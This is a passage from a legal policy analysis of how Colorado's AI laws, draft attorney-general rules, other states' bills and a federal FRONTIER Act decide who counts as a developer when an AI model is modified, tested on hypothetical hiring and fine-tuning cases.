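Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but urged legislators to refine its definitions before it took effect, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges*. Industry groups soon proposed new wording.

BSA, a trade group for business software companies, had praised the focus on high-risk uses in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*. In December 2024 it offered a marked-up version with two tests for what counts as modifying a system. Giving an ordinary system a purpose that made it high-risk would count. If the system was already high-risk, the modifier would have to change its core capabilities in a way that materially increased foreseeable risks of discrimination. A modifier would be responsible only for the risk it introduced and the information it held.

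These tests are much easier to apply to general-purpose models, but other parts of BSA's draft would have removed many companies from the act. Only someone who made a system publicly available could be a developer, which would have excluded the employer in Case A. The vendor of a general model would also have been excluded because it did not design the model for high-risk use, so Case A would have had a deployer but no developer. The deployer's duties would have been in doubt too. BSA limited high-risk systems to those intended for "making" a consequential decision, and the employer could have argued that its tool only advised the people who made it.

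*Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, would have counted a change only if it materially increased the "known" risk of discrimination. The groups considered "reasonably foreseeable" too vague and objected that developers would have to predict how people might use their systems. Their wording would have covered a change that made an existing bias worse. But it would also have rewarded an employer for not testing its tool, because it is hard to call a risk known if nobody has looked for it.

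Consumer, labour and civil rights groups defended the act and wanted it stronger. The public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, a set of slides for the state's AI task force, warned that companies would exploit any definition that let them decide whether the law applied. Its example was a New York City ordinance on hiring software, which covered only tools that largely replaced human judgement. According to a study the coalition cited, employers almost totally ignored the ordinance. The slides did not discuss the modification test, but the warning applies well to the "known risk" proposal.

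The coalition also wanted to narrow the small-business exemption, because its 50-employee limit was far higher than those in other civil rights laws and a small firm can use a tool on very many people. It preferred a ban on discriminatory systems to a duty of care. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law* cited the organization's 2024 survey of more than 2,000 adults, in which overwhelming majorities wanted explanations of AI-driven hiring decisions and a right to correct errors.

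The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) found firm disagreement over the duty of care and the small-business exemption. It suggested that the dispute over how to define a modification might become irrelevant if everyone agreed to impact assessments at fixed intervals. Fixed intervals would have settled when a deployer needed a new assessment, but the definition would still have determined who was a developer.

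A 2025 bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have deleted the definition. Anyone who modified a system that made or substantially influenced consequential decisions would have been a developer, regardless of the size of the change or its effect on discrimination. Developer status would have demanded less, however, because the bill would also have abolished the duty of care. An original developer could have avoided that status by using contract terms that prohibited consequential uses and warned modifiers that they might become developers themselves.

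The bill also exempted anyone who offered a system with open weights. As introduced, the exemption would apparently have protected a company that tuned a model specifically for hiring, if it published the result under a sufficiently free licence.

The proposals would have given different answers in Case A, assuming that the base model is a general-purpose one.

| Version | Is the employer a developer? | Does the vendor have a developer's duties? |
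|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | Probably, if it tuned the model on past hiring decisions | Arguable; yes if it contracted for hiring use |
| BSA's draft | No, unless it offers the tool publicly | No |
| Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and Chamber draft | Only if it materially increased a known risk, or "developed" the tool | Arguable, but limited to known risks |
| 2025 bill | Probably | No, if it uses the right contract terms |

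None of these proposals became law. Consumer Reports (2025) and other public interest groups asked legislators to reject any delay, but after negotiations failed the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, according to Rice's *SB 189* (2026). In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that its discrimination provisions were unconstitutional, as the privacy group EPIC reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In May, before the act took effect, the legislature repealed and replaced it. No court or regulator applied the modification test, so none decided how much bias hiring records had to contain before tuning a model on them made an employer a developer.

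## Who is the developer under Colorado's 2026 replacement law

Colorado's replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, kept the term "intentional and substantial modification" but changed its meaning. A change counted under the 2024 act if it created a new risk of discrimination, whereas it now counts if it gives the system a materially different use. A company can usually tell that from its contracts and settings, without testing for bias.

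The law applies to decisions that companies make from 1 January 2027. A company first has to check whether its tool is automated decision-making technology, then whether the tool materially influences an important decision. Who built the tool or adapted it for that use matters only if the answer to both questions is yes.

### Is the tool automated decision-making technology?

Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or a ranking, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Zweifel-Keegan points out that a tool can count as ADMT without deciding anything on its own.

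The law excludes 14 named technologies, including calculators, databases and spell-checkers. It also excludes a tool that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A program that only condenses each job application to half a page is therefore excluded, but one that also scores each applicant out of ten is probably covered, because it does more than summarise.

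The law excludes a general chatbot if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and if it has an acceptable use policy that forbids such use. A vendor without that policy can't rely on the exclusion, even if it never expected anyone to use its chatbot for hiring.

The first condition refers to what "a person" intends but does not specify which person. Suppose a manager ignores the vendor's policy, pastes in 50 job applications and asks the chatbot whom to interview. The manager clearly intends to use it in a consequential decision, so this use probably falls outside the exclusion. The vendor can still argue that the product it sold qualifies for the exclusion. If only the vendor's intention mattered, an employer could escape the law by breaking the vendor's rules, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

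### Does it materially influence a consequential decision?

An ADMT becomes a "covered ADMT" when someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. The new law covers decisions in the same fields as the 2024 act, such as employment, housing and insurance, except for legal services.

The 2026 law has no exemption for small organisations, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it covers nonprofits too. A 30-person firm therefore no longer has an exemption to lose by training a tool on its own data.

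An output materially influences a decision only if it is more than a "de minimis", or trivial, factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The 2024 act required only that an output assist in the decision and be capable of altering it. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses the proposal containing this wording, calls the new test a higher bar.

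How much higher depends on the attorney general, whom the law allows to clarify the phrase through rules. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards:

- **Standard 1** treats a factor as de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental, even if other factors mattered more.
- **Standard 2** treats a factor as de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor". That may be so when other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

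Both standards presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviews the output or receives information screened by it, and the decision is consistent with the output. The company can then produce evidence to the contrary.

The difference is easiest to see in Case A. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the recruiter opens only the 100 applications that the tool ranks highest. The ranking decides the outcome for the other 900 under either standard. But suppose the recruiter reads the whole file of the person ranked 60th and rejects them for lack of experience. Under Standard 1, the employer would need something like a record that the recruiter reached that view before seeing the ranking. Under Standard 2, the employer could rely on the recruiter's own review of the file, if the recruiter understood the job and had authority to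 decide.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns that this choice will determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. Byte Back expects Standard 2 to make it easier for companies to show that the law does not cover their tools.

The department chose Standard 2 in a revised draft of 6 October. Crenshaw's (2026) submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, supports that choice but objects to the presumption. A trained reviewer who independently agrees with an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so Crenshaw argues that it confuses correlation with causation. The objection has some merit, since a better tool will agree with good reviewers more often. But the presumption only requires the employer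 to produce evidence that the employer is best placed to keep, and the law expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions.

Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis". Standard 2 has much the same requirements as California's rules on automated decisions, which also start in January. Under those rules, as Zweifel-Keegan describes them, a tool is not covered if a human who can interpret its output reviews other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Standard 2 would make it easier for an employer in both states to use one procedure, but it covers fewer of the decisions a tool has influenced.

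### When a change makes someone a developer

A company doing business in Colorado can become a developer in three ways. It can develop, sell, license or otherwise commercially supply a covered ADMT. It can develop a component meant for one. Or it can intentionally and substantially modify an ADMT "such that it becomes a covered ADMT".

The Colorado General Assembly defines such a modification as a deliberate change to an ADMT that materially alters its use. That use may be one that a company intended, documented, advertised, contracted for or configured the system for. BSA had proposed a partly similar test in 2024.

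Retraining that does not change how a system is used is at most a "material update". That term covers a new version of a covered ADMT, including a change to its model weights or default settings, if the developer should know that it is likely to materially affect the ADMT's relevant performance or stated purpose. A developer must tell deployers about material updates, but a deployer does not become a developer by making one.

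| Change | Materially different use? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An employer retrains its hiring tool every month on new recruiting records | No | Not a modification |
| A seller moves its hiring tool to a newer base model | No | Material update, if it is likely to materially affect the rankings |
| A bank configures a tool for scoring sales leads to score loan applicants | Yes | Modification, even if the weights stay the same |
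| A landlord adapts a hiring tool to choose tenants | Yes | Modification, but the tool was already a covered ADMT |
| A seller corrects a spelling mistake on the results page | No | Neither |

The employer that retrains its tool could be making the rankings much more biased. Under the previous law, that could have made the employer a developer. The new test is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on whether retraining increases bias, which remains a matter for discrimination law.

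Read literally, the law doesn't make the landlord a developer for adapting the hiring tool. A tool that someone already uses to choose employees is a covered ADMT, so it can't become one when the landlord modifies it. The attorney general could reply that the landlord has "developed" a new covered ADMT, or that each deployment is a separate system. With either argument, the attorney general would also have to show that the exclusion for internal use doesn't apply.

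### The three exclusions

A company isn't a developer if it develops and uses an ADMT for internal purposes and doesn't make it available to another person for use in a consequential decision. The law gives activities by affiliates and commercial support functions as examples, so a parent company can probably share a tool with its subsidiaries.

The exclusion mentions a company that "develops and uses" a system but not one that modifies it. On the narrowest reading, a company that built a hiring tool from scratch would be exempt, while one that adapted a vendor's model for the same job would not. That result has no obvious purpose, and a court would probably treat modifying as a kind of developing.

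One could also argue that hiring isn't an internal purpose because the applicants are outsiders, but the neighbouring exclusion for research suggests otherwise. The research exclusion applies only if the researchers do not use the ADMT in a consequential decision. The internal-use exclusion has no such condition and prohibits only supplying the tool to someone else for use in such a decision.

A company that made an ADMT commercially available isn't a developer if an unaffiliated person modifies it in a way that changes its use. This is Colorado's version of the transfer of responsibility in SB 1047, but without that bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 computing operations.

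The exclusion's wording doesn't match the definition of a modification. The definition requires a *deliberate* and *material* change of use, while the exclusion requires only a change. Suppose a seller documents its hiring tool as intended for office jobs, and a customer alters the settings to rank warehouse workers. A court might well decide that this change is not material. The customer would then not have made a modification, but the seller could still claim the exclusion, and the altered tool would have no developer. The exclusion also lists the "marketed" use, which the definition omits, but that probably matters less because both include the advertised use.

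A bigger problem is that the exclusion is not limited to the altered version. Read literally, it removes the seller from the definition of a developer entirely, so one customer's change could end the seller's duties to every other customer. A court would almost certainly apply the exclusion only to the system that the customer changed.

A company that makes a component isn't a developer if someone builds the component into a covered ADMT without the company's "actual knowledge". This standard favors suppliers because it isn't enough that the company should have known, and it gives them a reason not to ask how customers use their components. The law doesn't specify whether the company must know about the particular product, or only that customers regularly use its component for the kinds of decisions the law covers.

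The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) asked in June which facts should determine whether a company intended a component to be used in a covered ADMT, and whether the definitions of developer and deployer were clear enough. The draft rules published in August did not fully answer either question.

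### Case A under the new law

The employer's tool is an ADMT because it ranks people from their applications, and its rankings materially influence hiring, at least for applicants whose files nobody opens. The employer is therefore a deployer. It also configured a general-purpose model for hiring, which looks like a modification. If the chatbot exclusion covered the original model, that model was not an ADMT, and it is more natural to say that the employer "developed" a covered ADMT by turning the model into a hiring tool.

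Under either description, the employer probably qualifies for the internal-use exclusion and remains only a deployer. Under the 2024 act, tuning the model on past hiring decisions would probably have made the employer a developer as well. The earlier comparison of 1,000 applications, in which tuning cut the number of women chosen from 49 to 31, would no longer affect whether the employer counts as a developer, but it would still be important evidence in a discrimination suit.

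As a deployer, the employer must do the following:

- give applicants a clear notice that it uses a covered ADMT, which it can do with a prominent public notice near the application form;
- within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information;
- on request, tell a rejected applicant how to correct inaccurate personal data, and offer human review as far as is commercially reasonable;
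- keep records for at least three years.

The risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments of the 2024 act are gone.

One of these duties fits poorly when the deployer built the tool itself. A rejected applicant can ask for the name of the tool's developer and the sources of the personal data used, but only to the extent that the deployer receives this information from the developer. In Case A there may be no developer to supply it, so the employer could claim that it has nothing to pass on, even though it chose the training records itself. The attorney general would have a strong argument that the clause was written for companies that bought their tools and doesn't let a company withhold what it already knows.

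The vendor is probably a developer if it advertised its tuning service for recruitment or agreed in a contract that the model would rank applicants, because the use has not changed. If it sold a general-purpose model under terms that prohibited using it for consequential decisions, the vendor can rely on the exclusion for earlier developers, and perhaps on the one for component makers.

The vendor's machines processed the employer's hiring records, but an automated tuning job doesn't prove that anyone at the vendor knew what the records were for. An email in which a vendor's salesperson helped plan the project would be much better evidence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give a frontier developer some reason to inspect tuning jobs for dangerous capabilities. The more closely a vendor inspects these jobs, the harder it will be to deny knowing that a customer was building a hiring tool.

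Cases B, C and D remain outside the law unless someone uses the resulting models for covered decisions.

### If the employer sells the tool

Suppose the employer licenses its tool to 40 other companies. It is now a developer because it commercially supplies a covered ADMT, and it loses the internal-use exclusion because it makes the system available to others. Its developer status doesn't depend on how much computing it used or whether the tuning introduced a bias. It is also still a deployer for its own hiring.

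The Colorado General Assembly requires a developer to make the following available to each deployer:

- the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used in training, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- other information that the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to consumers.

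It must also notify deployers within a reasonable time of material updates, modifications and changes in the tool's intended use or limitations, and keep records for three years. These duties apply only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions, as the employer has done.

The seller may be unable to describe the data behind the vendor's base model. The words "to the extent known" protect it there, but it does know about its own hiring records. If it has run the comparison and seen the number of women fall to 31, it has to disclose a known risk, whereas it may have little to disclose if it has never tested the tool. The department has asked whether developers should have to reveal their test results, or admit that they ran no tests. Requiring that admission would do the most to remove the advantage of not testing.

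A customer may later tune the licensed tool on its own recruiting records. Because the tool is still used for hiring, the customer remains a deployer and the seller remains the developer, even though the seller has never seen those records. The 2024 law's test, which was based on new discrimination risk, would often have made the customer a developer in this case, matching responsibility more closely to conduct.

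The company would find it harder to meet these duties if it published the tuned weights for anyone to download. The law has no exemption for open weights. The company could post the documentation publicly, but it may use public release notes for later changes only if it also notifies each deployer directly, which it can't do for strangers who downloaded a file. A court might accept reasonable efforts, though the text doesn't offer that defence.

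Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, unless the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### Discrimination suits and indemnities

The new law provides that a developer or deployer may be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws for a decision that a covered ADMT materially influenced, and that a court must decide each party's share of the fault. It imposes no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

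Suppose a customer of the employer in the last example tunes the tool on records that favour men, and rejected women win $1 million. The court finds the customer 80 percent at fault ($800,000) for its choice of records and the seller 20 percent at fault ($200,000) for failing to warn that tuning could bias the tool. If the seller is bankrupt, other law determines whether the women can collect its share from the customer, because the act neither creates joint liability nor removes any that existing law permits.

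A developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a customer uses a hiring tool to choose tenants without the seller's agreement, the customer can't pass part of the fault to the seller. A seller that forbids hiring in its terms but advertises the tool to recruiters has still marketed it for hiring, so the disclaimer doesn't rule out liability.

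It is less clear whether the provision lets people sue developers whom they could not have sued before. Discrimination laws mostly address employers, landlords and lenders. The phrase "may be held liable", applied to developers, suggests that the legislature wanted to reach software suppliers too. But the act states twice that it creates no new private right of action. The safer reading is that a claimant still needs a basis in existing law, and the new provision then governs how the court divides fault.

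In Case A, where the employer is the only user, there may be nobody to share the loss. If the definition of a developer excludes the vendor, the provision assigns the vendor no fault, and the employer will probably bear the whole loss.

Developers and deployers can't undo this division by contract. The law voids a term that indemnifies either of them against discrimination damages resulting from its own acts or omissions in using ADMT for consequential decisions. A seller therefore can't make its 40 customers pay for the seller's mistakes, and a large customer can't make a small seller pay for the customer's. SB 1047 had a similar ban protecting those who used a developer's products, while Colorado's protects both sides.

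An indemnity for the developer is still valid if the customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended, marketed or contracted for, and the developer met its documentation duties. Sellers therefore have good reason to describe a tool's intended uses carefully, since incomplete documentation could invalidate the indemnity. The law also still allows insurance. It is less clear whether the ban covers a cap on what one company can recover from the other, because the ban includes terms that have the "effect" of an indemnity but otherwise leaves commercial contracts alone.

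### The attorney general's rules

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in the draft of 11 August, mainly adds a new role, the "midstream developer", for anyone who builds a covered ADMT into their own covered product and supplies that product to others. If the recipient will configure the product further, the midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to obtain the earlier developer's documentation and pass it on. The draft doesn't define a modification or resolve the mismatches in the exclusions.

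The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models and sells it to customers who add their own data. The employer that licenses its hiring tool is in a similar position. But the rule applies to a company that integrates a *covered* ADMT, and a general-purpose model often isn't one, so its vendor may have no duty to write the documentation the midstream developer is supposed to collect. The example requires the documents only "to the extent possible", which eases the problem. The rule also cites the wrong section of the act for these documents, presumably by mistake.

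The draft rules add detail for developers generally, who would have to name the types of decision for which their tools are and are not intended, and disclose whether the training data included sensitive or biometric data. They could withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and would have to cite their legal authority for doing so. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) lists testing among the disclosures these rules require of developers, but the draft rules for developers contain no such requirement.

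The department also asked how to treat a vendor that operates the tool on a deployer's behalf, as the vendor in Case A does. It gave the example of a staffing agency that runs an ADMT and an employer that relies on the output, and asked which of them should owe the deployer's duties. The answer could matter more to applicants than the definition of a developer, because the agency may be the only company they deal with.

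Business groups mostly want narrower rules and more time to comply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the department in its early comments that the act could cover a very broad range of ordinary business activity. By October, Crenshaw was asking for at least 12 months after the final rules were published before anyone had to comply. He also objected to a provision requiring deployers to name each source of personal data and presuming that they know their vendors' sources. The act requires only the types, categories and sources of the data, and he proposed letting companies describe sources by category. His objection has some force for a company that bought a finished tool, but much less for one that selected the training records.

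Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws. The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the draft a positive step but argued that several provisions would let deployers evade responsibility. That concern applies to Standard 2, under which an employer could point to a reviewer's expertise and authority even when the tool had shaped the reviewer's opinion.

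### xAI's lawsuit and enforcement in 2027

xAI filed its suit in April 2026, before the replacement law existed, and aimed it at the 2024 act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed he would not enforce the original law that summer, while the new legislation was pending implementation.

In October, Mills described enforcement as "currently suspended" because of the suit. That most likely refers to the 2024 act, which was due to start on 30 June. Evidence from the autumn suggests that the attorney general expects to enforce the replacement. According to Crenshaw, the letter accompanying the October draft contained a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and to use appropriate discretion while companies adapt. Such a promise would be unnecessary if a court order or an agreement had already ruled out enforcement.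 On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the date the duties begin.

The repeal also removed much of what xAI had challenged, since its complaint concerned the discrimination provisions and the new law mainly requires notices and documentation. xAI could challenge those requirements too, but it would need different arguments. A federal challenge also remains possible, because the Trump administration has issued an executive order against state AI laws.

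The attorney general must adopt rules on consumer notices and human review by 1 January 2027, but does not appear to have published final versions as of early December 2026. Byte Back notes that the statutory duties apply from 1 January whether or not the rules are finished. The promise of discretion also doesn't bind the attorney general, so a company that sells a modified hiring tool in Colorado should have its documentation ready by that date.

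## How other states' bills and the federal draft word the rule

In early 2025, Virginia's General Assembly passed HB 2094, the *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*, which was similar to Colorado's 2024 act. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. The bill kept a separate test for general-purpose models that Colorado's legislators had removed from their bill. That test leads to a different result in Case A.

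### Virginia's two tests for a modification

HB 2094 counted a deliberate change to an AI system as an "intentional and substantial modification" if it created a "new material risk of algorithmic discrimination". A deliberate change to a general-purpose model also counted if it materially altered the model's purpose, as it did under the test that Colorado dropped.

The employer in Case A did that by making a hiring tool, so its tuning was a modification even if it added no bias.

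An exclusion for customisation by deployers might still have covered the employer. The exclusion applied only if the customisation had a legitimate, nondiscriminatory business reason, stayed within the tool's scope and purpose, and left the risk of discrimination materially unchanged. An employer could argue that ranking applicants is within the scope of a model built for almost any task. But the employer could not claim that the risk was unchanged if the tuned model chose far fewer women, as in the earlier example.

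A deployer that modified a system became a developer only if someone made the system available to other deployers or to consumers. The employer kept its tool in-house, so it remained a deployer. However, a separate clause required any deployer that modified a high-risk system to meet the developers' documentation and disclosure requirements.

It is unclear how much work this clause would have created. Under the requirements it referred to, a developer that was also the deployer had to write documentation only if it supplied the system to an unaffiliated company or "as otherwise required by law". The employer could have claimed this exemption, but Virginia's attorney general could have replied that the clause on deployers was itself such a law, since it would otherwise have had almost no effect. The employer could also have argued that the vendor's model was not a high-risk system until the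 employer changed it, so the employer had never modified a high-risk system.

Under HB 2094, the original developer of a high-risk system kept its duties after another company modified the system, but each developer was responsible only for its own contribution. For example, a company that sold a hiring tool still had to document its own work after another company retrained and resold the tool, but not the retraining. The vendor of a general-purpose model probably had no duties in Case A, because a high-risk system had to be "specifically intended" for consequential decisions.

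The bill also covered fewer hiring tools than Colorado's act did. An output was a substantial factor only if the company relied on it without human review or without meaningful human consideration. The bill covered a tool if a recruiter rejected low-ranked applicants without looking at their applications, but probably not if the recruiter read every application carefully.

Virginia's bill also left unclear whether job applicants counted as consumers. It listed access to employment among the consequential decisions about consumers, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an "employment context". A court would probably have treated applicants as consumers, since otherwise the reference to employment would have had no effect.

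Another version of the Virginia bill defined an "integrator" as a company that knowingly built someone else's high-risk system into an application and marketed it under its own name. An integrator was generally neither a developer nor a deployer. The legislature left this role out of the text it passed.

### Connecticut and Texas

The 2024 version of Connecticut's SB 2 had much the same test for general-purpose models, so the employer's change of purpose would have mattered there too. The state Senate passed versions of SB 2 in 2024 and 2025, but neither became law. In 2026 Connecticut enacted SB 5, and some of its duties began in October. The law requires employers that give notice of mass layoffs to tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That requirement depends on how the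 employer used the AI, so it applies whether the employer tuned the model or bought it finished.

Texas's wording changed much more between its first bill and its final law. Under HB 1709, filed in December 2024, a deployer would have become a developer by putting its own name on a high-risk system, modifying a high-risk system that remained high-risk, or changing a system's purpose so that it became high-risk. The employer in Case A would have been a developer because it changed the model's purpose, regardless of the amount of computing or the effect on bias.

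Texas instead enacted HB 149, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has no modification test. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes does not by itself prove that intent. Because the prohibition covers both developers and deployers, the employer gains little by showing that it is only a deployer. If its tuning lowered women's scores by accident, it has not violated this provision, although other discrimination laws still apply. The original developer does not need a rule releasing it from responsibility for a customer's changes, because it is responsible only for what it intended.

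### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois is the third state with a frontier law, after California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its computing and revenue thresholds are the same as in the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026) notes that developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

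In Case C, the modifier's status in Illinois again depends on whether the original developer's computing counts towards the modifier's total. If the modifier is treated as a developer, it must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

If a court counted inherited compute and the modifier had revenue above $500 million, an auditor would have to examine how the modifier managed the risks of a model trained mostly by another company. The auditor could check the modifier's own tests and procedures, but would have much more trouble checking decisions made during the original training, because the modifier may have no records of them.

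### How the federal bill defines a frontier developer

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, they and four other members introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, H.R. 9925.

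The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), closely follows California's threshold and counting rule. But its counting rule refers to any "other substantial modification" of an earlier model, while California and New York use "material" instead of "substantial".

The federal bill's word "substantial" seems slightly more favorable to small modifiers than "material", since in ordinary usage a substantial change is a large one and a material change is one that matters. But the bill also defines "substantial modification" as a "significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. None of these needs much training, so the definition makes little sense in a rule for adding up training operations. The definition also covers only changes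 to a frontier model, whereas the counting rule refers to any earlier foundation model, including one below 10^26 operations like the base in Case B.

The drafters probably had transparency reports in mind when they wrote the definition, so a court would have good reason to give "substantial" its ordinary meaning in the counting rule. The bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment. Those criteria could separate trivial from serious fine-tuning, which the state laws do not do. The employer's 10^21 operations in Case A would count as trivial under any sensible criteria.

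The federal bill omits the words "has used, or intends to use", a less noticeable change that matters more for Case C. Those words are the best support in California's definition for counting only a company's own operations. The federal bill instead defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun training, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications".

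A reader could still take this to mean that the entity itself must have used that quantity. But the specifications include the original training run, and nothing else in the definition refers to the entity's own use. The modifiers in Cases B and C would therefore be in a noticeably weaker position than in California, though in Case B this would at least give the model a responsible developer. The employer in Case A would have to rely on its change being small.

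The definition also has a minor drafting error. It refers to specifications in "subsection (l)", but the bill numbers its definitions rather than lettering them. The intended reference is clearly the twelfth definition, that of a frontier model, since l is the twelfth letter.

### Size, reports and incidents

The federal bill measures size over the previous 36 months and includes spending on AI, while the states use revenue from one calendar year. Both approaches include affiliates.

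| Category | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | No such category |

If the modifier in Case C is a retailer with $10 billion in annual sales, and inherited compute counts, it is a large frontier developer in all three states. Under the federal bill it is an ordinary frontier developer unless it and its affiliates also spent heavily on other AI projects, because its $69 million of computing is far below the $1 billion threshold. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would get the opposite result. The federal test therefore tracks AI work much more closely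 than the states' revenue tests do.

The federal bill would still expose ordinary frontier developers to fines, whereas California's and New York's laws fine only large developers. Under the bill, any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

The definition of a substantial modification would also affect when a vendor must publish a report. A vendor that has released a model through a chat product and later opens it to fine-tuning probably needs no new report under state law. The U.S. House text lists a new fine-tuning capability as an example of a substantial modification, so the vendor would need a report if the change called for an assessment of catastrophic risk. That makes sense because the vendor has to consider other people's changes before it allows them.

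A developer might retrain a model to be more capable and offer it in the same way as before. Under a literal reading of the definition, the developer has not changed how the model is deployed, so it would need a report only if the result counted as a new model or had a new feature. The Commerce criteria could partly address this, but a regulation can't entirely rewrite the definition.

California and New York require developers to report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The federal bill's incident-reporting rule has no such condition. If the original developer in Case C had published its weights under a licence that forbade removing safeguards, and learned that someone had removed them, it might have to report this within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. The developer could object that the altered copy is no longer its own frontier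 model. If that objection failed, a popular open-weight model could lead to thousands of reports, most of them useless to the government.

### Emergency orders and copies of a model

The federal bill mentions modified and distilled models most directly in its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use or deployment, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order after a new finding.

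Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to any model produced by modifying the named model's weights. The bill lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging with another model, and two ways of shrinking a model: pruning, which removes weights, and quantization, which stores them less precisely. The order would also apply to a model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations, if someone developed that model after the developer received the order. Neither rule sets a minimum amount of computing.

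The list of people bound by an order is narrower than the list of models. It covers the frontier developer, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. The effects on the cases are as follows:

- In **Case A**, the vendor would have to apply the restriction to the employer's tuned model, which runs on the vendor's machines.
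- In **Case C**, an order against the original developer would name a model whose modified version is in someone else's hands. A modifier that had merely downloaded the weights would probably not be bound, because it is not acting together with the original developer. If the modifier counted as a frontier developer, the Secretary could issue an order against it directly.
- In **Case D**, the order would not apply automatically if the company had finished distilling its model before the order. If the company distilled it afterwards, the model would be covered, but the company would be bound only if it was acting in concert with the teacher's developer.

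This is the only rule on distillation in the July bill. The clause New York dropped would have made some distilled models frontier models from the start, whereas the federal rule would matter only in an emergency, and mainly to companies that continued to work with the original developer. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was wilful, up to ten years in prison.

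### Which state laws the bill would displace

The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, or reports of safety incidents. These obligations are the core of all three state frontier laws. The bar has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes.

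The word "new" in the federal bill could mean additional to the federal duties or created after Congress acts. A court would more likely choose the first meaning, because the bill prohibits enforcing such requirements as well as adopting them, and its sponsors said they wanted a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork. California could argue for the second, under which SB 53's duties would not be new because they already existed. Congress could settle this by specifying a cutoff date for state requirements.

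| State law | Likely effect of the July text |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Displaces the frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but probably not the whistleblower protections |
| New York RAISE Act | Displaces the frameworks and reports, and arguably the ownership statement |
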